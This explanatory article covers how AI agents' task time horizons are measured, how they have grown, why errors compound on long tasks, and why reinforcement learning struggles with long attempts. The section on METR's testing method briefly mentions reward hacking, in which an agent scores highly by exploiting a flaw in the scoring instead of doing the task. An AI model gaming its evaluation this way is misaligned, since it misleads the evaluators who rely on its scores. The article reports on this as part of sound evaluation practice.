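# How language models come to work autonomously on longer tasks, and how they learn to judge partial progress

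## What a time horizon measures and how long it is now

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program that writes text and code) connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web or start an experiment. In early 2023, the best models could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a few minutes. By November 2026, the best models reportedly finish jobs that take a person about a working week. The usual measure of this change is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it.

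A short task soon produces an answer that somebody can check. A task that takes several days first produces plans, drafts and unfinished programs. For most of that time there is no final result to check, so the agent has to judge for itself whether it is making progress. A model might learn to do this largely through its training.

### How developers train an agent and how it runs

The first and largest phase of training is pretraining. A developer collects a vast body of text and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this a very large number of times produces a base model. It can plausibly continue almost any document,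 from a bug report to a sonnet, but it does not reliably follow instructions or complete tasks.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The simplest arrangement gives a single score at the end, such as 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. This is called an outcome reward, and it carries no information about which steps helped. It also requires an easy way to check the result, which mathematics and programming have but much other work lacks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that developers now use RL to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, with striking results where answers are easy to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that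 the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

To turn the trained model into an agent, a developer puts it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, files, memory and checks. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model writes a reply, which may contain reasoning and then a request, for instance to run a test file. The harness runs the file and adds the output, called an observation, to the model's input. The model then replies to the updated input, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on tokens or time. The full record of one attempt, including all the model's replies, actions and observations, is called a trajectory.

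The harness can change the result. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what agents can do, moved its tests from one harness, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, and ran five models in both on the same tasks. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the horizons, but strictly speaking, a horizon describes a model in a particular harness.

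### From human working time to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as a way to express AI capabilities in terms of human capabilities. METR explained in its announcement of the same title (2025) that it chose task length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps, and because the time experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

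METR starts with a set of tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models. Each task has a success criterion that a program can check, and each must be a single, connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

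METR then hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They get mostly the same instructions and tools as the agents and are asked to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded (the *n*th root of the product of their *n* times), which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

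To test a model, METR's staff choose and adjust a harness on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six independent times on every task in the main set. They check the results for reward hacking, in which a run gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide how to rescore those runs.

The last step turns successes and failures into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the model's success against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve can take the form

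p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success and the fit chooses *h* and β. When *t* equals *h* the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon, set p(t) to 0.8 and solve, which gives t = h × 4^(−1/β). With *h* at two hours and β at 1, for example, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A flatter curve pulls the two further apart: The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% for that model and only 27 minutes at 80%. To find the margin of error METR redraws its sample of task families, tasks and runs many times over, fits the curve again each time and looks at how widely the answers spread.

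The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write in one go what a programmer would write in many passes, and they need to look up less.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the test. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models, but a task can be trivial for a model while another that would take the same programmer just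 as long is hopeless for it.

A time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. METR's testers start each task with no knowledge of the project, and METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already works on the code might need far less time.

### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and re-estimated 14 models on it. The first five rows below come from that release, which METR published before correcting an error in its fitting in March 2026. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). The newest value, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is a press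 figure that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats from The Information.

| Model | 50% horizon | Margin of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
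| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | roughly 16 hours | at the edge of what the test can measure | Faster, Please! |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | none given | Faisal |

The margins widen towards the bottom because METR runs short of tasks that are hard enough. To place the point where a model succeeds half the time, it needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, which left little to fix an upper bound. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Human timings are also scarce for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the other lengths are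 estimates. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects how fast the horizon appears to grow. When METR switched to the new task collection, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. The switch shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the change in tasks, but both collections show shorter doubling times in recent years than over the full period.

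METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 by publishing *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

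That is about 110 days, between METR's two January figures of 89 and 131. On its face, the trend of the past three years has continued at about the same pace on the new tasks. Both press accounts describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but METR's own figure in March 2025 was seven months, so anyone relying on the press accounts would miss how much the estimate has shortened. The working-week figure deserves less confidence than the earlier entries in the table because it is third-hand and has no margin of error, and because most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, as Faisal notes. A horizon this long therefore depends in good part on expert opinion about how long a person would have needed.

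### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on how well its agents do the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* explains that success means the agent did the task without human intervention.

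These numbers imply a time horizon much shorter than a working week. To convert them roughly into METR's terms, one can treat all the tasks in each band as if they sat at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw a logistic curve through the two October rates. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with about 40 hours in a working week. The same method gives about 50 minutes for March, so the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work would have doubled in about five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon would have barely grown, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. This last comparison is the least reliable, because the 80% values lie far outside the range the rates cover and a curve fitted to only two points leaves no data to test it.

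Task length only partly determines success on this work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. This 54-point range is much larger than the 11-point difference between the two length bands, though the kinds of work may also differ in length. TechRadar also reports that between August and October the success rate was 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

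Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the rise in the success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. A researcher who has learned what the agents are good at will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model is no better. The bias could also run the other way, if growing trust leads people to delegate harder work. METR's benchmark avoids this problem because its set of tasks is fixed.

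In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam draws a much stronger conclusion from the company data. He argues that charts like METR's badly mislead readers about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside the two companies at around nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools. He compares these with estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, on which a rise of about five points has gone with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or roughly six and nine hours. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of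 METR's chart would predict.

Naam grants that the charts may be right about the benchmark they measure, and that mostly answers his objection, since METR and OpenAI used different tasks. METR had already written on its own page that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, that agents did worse on messier ones, and that their performance drops substantially when the whole result is judged by people instead of scored by an automatic test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes a longer list from METR's original paper. The tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, seldom require economising on a limited resource, and seldom penalise a mistake. Witkin concludes from this that we learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. That seems too strong, because on the same tasks, and with much the same method, Opus 4.5's horizon is about 90 times GPT-4's, which is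 more than any reasonable margin of error could explain. But the list does give reason to doubt that a model's horizon would be equally long on office work.

Differences in whose time is measured can explain part of Naam's gap. METR's times are those of newcomers, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. At that upper limit, if OpenAI's lengths reflect people who know the code, 16 minutes of their time could correspond to more than two and a half hours on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. The figure of six to nine hours may also contribute to the gap, because it comes from extending a relation between two scores beyond the models on which METR measured it. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Mythos Preview.

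The length of a task doesn't show whether the finished work is any good. TechRadar reports that OpenAI researchers found that work which looked complete could contain mistakes that took a person substantial effort to fix, and that agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

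## Why long tasks fail, and what catching errors is worth

An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a long task than on a short one. If a single mistake ruins the result, an agent that looks almost perfect on short tasks will fail most long ones. For the same reason, a small drop in its error rate can let it complete much longer tasks.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose too that success at one step has no effect on the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and its chance of completing the whole task is p^n. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

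n = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that is right 99% of the time reaches its 50% length at 69 steps. At 99.9% the length is 693 steps.

The length grows this fast because it is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, e = 1 − p. When e is small, ln p is close to −e, so the 50% length is about 0.69/e, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the errors and lengthens the task from 6.6 steps to 7.3, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes half of them and lengthens the task from 34 steps to 69.

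Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An agent whose accuracy per step improves from 98% to 99%, then to 99.5% and 99.75%, doubles its 50% length three times. But its score on single steps rises by one percentage point, then half a point, then a quarter, so a chart of those scores would suggest that progress is slowing. Similar assumptions can also support pessimism. Sinha and colleagues trace theirs to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that the model writes one token after another). Which view is right depends on how low the error rate can go and whether a mistake really is final.

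### The half-life model and its test

Steps are hard to count in real work, where writing one function might be a single step or thirty. The philosopher Toby Ord got around this by counting human working time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

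S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is both the agent's half-life and its 50% horizon. The formula gives the same chance of success whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the good fit to METR's early data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

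The half-life model also predicts how far the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The best model when Ord wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise.

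Newer models fit the predictions less well. The measured values below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, after the March correction. Each prediction is 0.32 times the model's 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon (95% interval) | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 49 min (21 to 105 min) | 0.17 |
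| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 66 min (32 to 132 min) | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 min (27 to 170 min) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 90 min (52 to 159 min) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 54 min (24 to 109 min) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7 hours) | 0.18 |

The half-life model is furthest off for Opus 4.6. It predicts 3.9 hours, more than three times the measured 70 minutes and well above the top of the interval. For four of the other five models the prediction falls inside the interval, and for GPT-5.4 it is at the edge, so none of these five results alone would rule out the half-life model. But the prediction is too high for all six models. Because they were measured on the same tasks, this is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be, but it still suggests that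 success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies.

### What a flatter curve can mean

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale, and *k* sets how the chance of failure changes over time. When *k* is 1, the chance is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The chance falls over time when *k* is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the humans who had attempted the same tasks. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute of work as it gets further into a task. Lowering *k* from 1 to 0.6 reduces the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.32 to 0.15.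 For Opus 4.6, that gives an 80% horizon of about 1.8 hours, which is within METR's interval.

Ord had already suggested another explanation in a footnote to his first paper, which is that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. If half the tasks had a half-life of one hour for a certain model and the other half had a half-life of 100 hours, the model would fail most of the risky tasks longer than an hour, and its successes on long tasks would come almost entirely from the safe ones. Across all the tasks, the 50% horizon would be 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon about 44 minutes. The ratio is again 0.15, even though the failure rate is constant within each task.

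Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve alone can't show which of the two explanations is right. If the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for all six models in the table, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly the same curve. If it is less than a quarter, failure rates that rise within each task are equally compatible with the curve. Hamilton's fits therefore don't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, however precisely METR measures the curve.

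Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how often repeated runs of a model on the same task agreed. If the chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, with every run succeeding or every run failing. In METR's data, 83% were. A model's success therefore depends heavily on which task it gets, even among tasks of the same length, as METR's results for GPT-5 had already suggested. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the time taken barely predicts how difficult the task is for AI models.

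Zhao used the repeated runs to test whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, a model is just as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. The curve of two successes out of two against task length should then match the ordinary success curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If the rate fell during a task, the shift would be at least one doubling, and if it rose, the shift would be smaller. In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose shift was clearly greater than one doubling. For the five strongest models in METR's older collection, the shift was clearly smaller. In the newer collection, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

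This is a problem for Ord's revised view, but it isn't good evidence for a rising failure rate. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so Zhao had to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that carries on for another hour. A small shift could instead mean that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for a model.

Part of the flatness comes from METR's method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours,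 the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the original gap disappears. The failures on short tasks are real and matter to anyone who wants reliable work, but they reveal little about how quickly a model's success falls off on tasks of several hours.

Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. If METR lists a six-hour task as a two-hour one, failures on it count against a model's record at two hours. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When METR tries to correct for these errors, it estimates that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of success on tasks of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 1 hour 16 minutes. Given the 50% figure, the half-life model would predict about two and a half hours for the 80% figure, about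 twice METR's estimate. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

Most likely, then, tasks differ a lot in difficulty and METR's method exaggerates the flatness. Mistakes may well compound within each task, but METR's data can't show it. The answer is even less certain at the reliability that much useful work requires. METR reports no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that this horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, and that the data don't favour either curve.

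### An experiment with the planning taken out

To see what happens inside a long task, Sinha and colleagues built one with steps they could count. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model was given all the knowledge it needed in the dictionary and the plan in the list of words, so any mistake was a failure to carry out the plan.

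In the main experiment, the models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. By the compounding formula, a 50% length of 15 steps corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They had more trouble keeping a running total while doing both.

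Larger models lasted considerably longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge and smaller models could already do a single step. This happens because errors compound, so a difference in accuracy too small to notice on the first turn becomes obvious after dozens of turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text the model had to read and the growing number of its own mistakes in that text. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, choosing what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers.

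They call this self-conditioning, and their plausible explanation is that a model trained to predict the next token tends to continue a record full of wrong answers with another wrong answer. Larger models were no less prone to it. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but got worse as errors in the history increased.

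Letting the model reason before it answered made the biggest difference. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have shifted them from continuing the text towards getting the task right. The experiment also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Earlier errors still lowered the accuracy of the Gemma 3 models, which were asked to think step by step but didn't have that training.

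Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could process at once while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not process more than six. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, processed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 processed 432 and GPT-5 processed 2,176. Taking a majority vote among several quick answers helped only slightly.

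These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, and current agents all reason before they act, so self-conditioning may affect them less. Sinha and colleagues also looked for it in more realistic work by reading annotated records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. They admit that judging which steps in these records are correct is subjective.

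Self-conditioning matters in most tasks, because an agent can usually go back and fix things, and an unnoticed mistake both does its own damage and makes further mistakes more likely. It would make no difference in a task that one mistake ruins, because the attempt has already failed before self-conditioning can begin.

### What catching errors is worth

A worked illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much an agent could gain by noticing its mistakes. Let the error rate per step be *e*, and suppose that a check catches a share *d* of the errors in time to repair them. The rate of errors that survive is then e(1 − d), and the 50% length is

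n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e(1 − d))

With an error rate of 1%, the results are as follows.

| Share of errors caught | Surviving errors per step | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 steps |
| 80% | 0.2% | 346 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 steps |

A check that catches 90% of errors helps as much as a model that makes 90% fewer. The last few percentage points of the catch rate bring the largest gains, as they do with accuracy. This calculation rests on three assumptions that don't quite hold in real work: the agent can undo every error it catches, the check is equally likely to catch any error, and false alarms do no harm.

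Some errors can't be undone. An agent may delete the only copy of a file, send an email to the wrong person or use up its budget. If half of the errors can't be undone, a check that catches 90% of all errors gives a 50% length of 126 steps instead of 693. A perfect check would raise it only to 138.

A check also tends to miss the errors that the agent was most likely to make. If the agent has misunderstood what the user wants, it will probably approve work that rests on the same misunderstanding. Suppose that the check always misses 30% of errors for this reason and catches 90% of the rest. The 50% length is then 187 steps, and catching all of the rest would raise it only to 231. Sinha and colleagues saw a version of this when they told models to recheck the running total at every turn. The reasoning models hardly improved, because they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. The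 Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled the space they had for input and their accuracy later collapsed. How well models catch errors in more realistic work is a separate question.

False alarms matter because correct steps are much more common than wrong ones. If a check catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, then at an error rate of 1%, about 85% of its alarms will be false. If the agent spoils one in ten of the correct steps it tries to fix, its 50% length falls from 693 steps to 116. If it spoils one in five, the length falls to 63, which is shorter than it would be without the check.

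The timing of checks also matters. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate per step faces a 690-step task and can check its work only at the end. It has about one chance in a thousand of finishing without an error, so it would need about a thousand attempts on average, or some 700,000 steps. Now suppose it can reliably check its work every 69 steps and return to the last good point if it finds an error. Each 69-step stretch succeeds about half the time, so it takes about two tries on average, and the agent finishes all ten stretches in about 1,400 steps.

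This is why an agent's ability to judge partial progress matters so much. Going back also helps only if the next try can turn out differently. On the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, an agent that started again would probably have failed again unless it had worked out what to change.

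## Why reinforcement learning was expected to slow down on long tasks

Reinforcement learning (RL) seems an obvious way to change what an agent does on its next try, but it has two problems that grow with the length of the task. It can score an attempt only after the attempt ends, and the agent learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. Several forecasters therefore expected progress on long tasks to slow as developers came to depend on RL. By METR's measure, progress hasn't slowed so far.

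### One update with an outcome reward

A common reinforcement learning method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A "policy" is the model's way of choosing its next action, which for a language model is the next token.

For one update on one task, the model makes *n* separate attempts, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. Each finished attempt gets an outcome reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's own score. The result is the attempt's advantage, which Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, write as

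A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

where r_i is the score of attempt *i*. Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures, in proportion to these numbers. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, which helps to keep training stable. Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

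The group average estimates how well the model usually does on the task. GRPO has no such estimate for any point inside an attempt, so a token that introduced the decisive idea gets the same credit as one in a pointless detour. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every attempt matches the average, so every advantage is 0 and the task doesn't change the model.

### Three costs of length

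A longer attempt takes more compute. For a group of 64 attempts, the model writes 640,000 tokens if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long and 64 million if each is a million, but the program returns 64 scores in both cases. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that writing new text also costs much more per token than processing existing text, as in pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), guessed that one long attempt at a hard programming task cost between $0.10 and $1, and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 attempts per task.

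Longer attempts also make it harder to tell which decisions affected the score. A successful attempt may include an hour of useless work, which the training update makes more likely too. When one bad decision out of 100 makes an attempt fail, the update also discourages the 99 good ones. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because good decisions appear more often in attempts that succeed, but this takes more attempts when each one contains more decisions. In a simple model where the score is the sum of *n* independent and equally important contributions, the number of attempts needed to detect the effect of any one contribution grows in proportion to *n*. If the length of each attempt also grows in proportion to *n*, the total compute grows with *n* squared.

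The third reason is that success becomes rarer on longer tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains no success is (1 − p)^64. At a success rate of 1%, 53% of groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. At 0.1%, the share is 94%. Under the half-life model, 0.1% is roughly the success rate on a task ten times as long as the language model's 50% horizon.

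In METR's data, success falls more gently than that on average, but a somewhat larger group of attempts is unlikely to help on tasks that a model fails every time. Such tasks are common even in mathematics. Qu and colleagues gave a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 tries at each problem in a set for RL training, and it failed every try on more than half of the problems.

### Counting the bits

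Toby Ord expressed the problem as a shortage of information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its outcome carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at a success rate of 50%. At 1% or 99% it is about 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise, and at 0.1% it is about 0.01.

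Ord considered 10,000 tokens a plausible length for an attempt when early reasoning models were trained, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks at the edge of what OpenAI's o3 could do, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token.

Pretraining tests the model on every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that a token gives a well-trained model about three bits of new information. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, which again gives three bits per token. By these estimates, RL on million-token tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

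Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit. He also grants that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for that task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. His best guess was that, with so little information to learn from, RL could still make models very good at the skills developers train, but would produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with each larger pretrained model.

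*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* extends the objection about usefulness. It observes that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and that clear gains sometimes appear after ten. Training the model to predict every token of its own successful attempts would supply more bits, but the essay reports that this works less well than RL in practice. It argues that most of the signal from predicting tokens concerns details irrelevant to success, which drown out the few that matter. An outcome reward supplies very little information, but nearly all of it is about succeeding at the task.

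The essay describes itself as speculative and accepts part of the argument it criticises. A few bits of well-targeted information can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore prepare the model with mid-training, where it continues to predict tokens, but in selected data such as records of agents at work. This raises the success rate before RL begins and leaves RL less to change.

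A large information penalty slows RL's progress only if the penalty grows during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, each tenfold increase in compute would still improve the model as much as the last. But longer attempts make the penalty grow. In the training behind DeepSeek's R1, the average response lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates.

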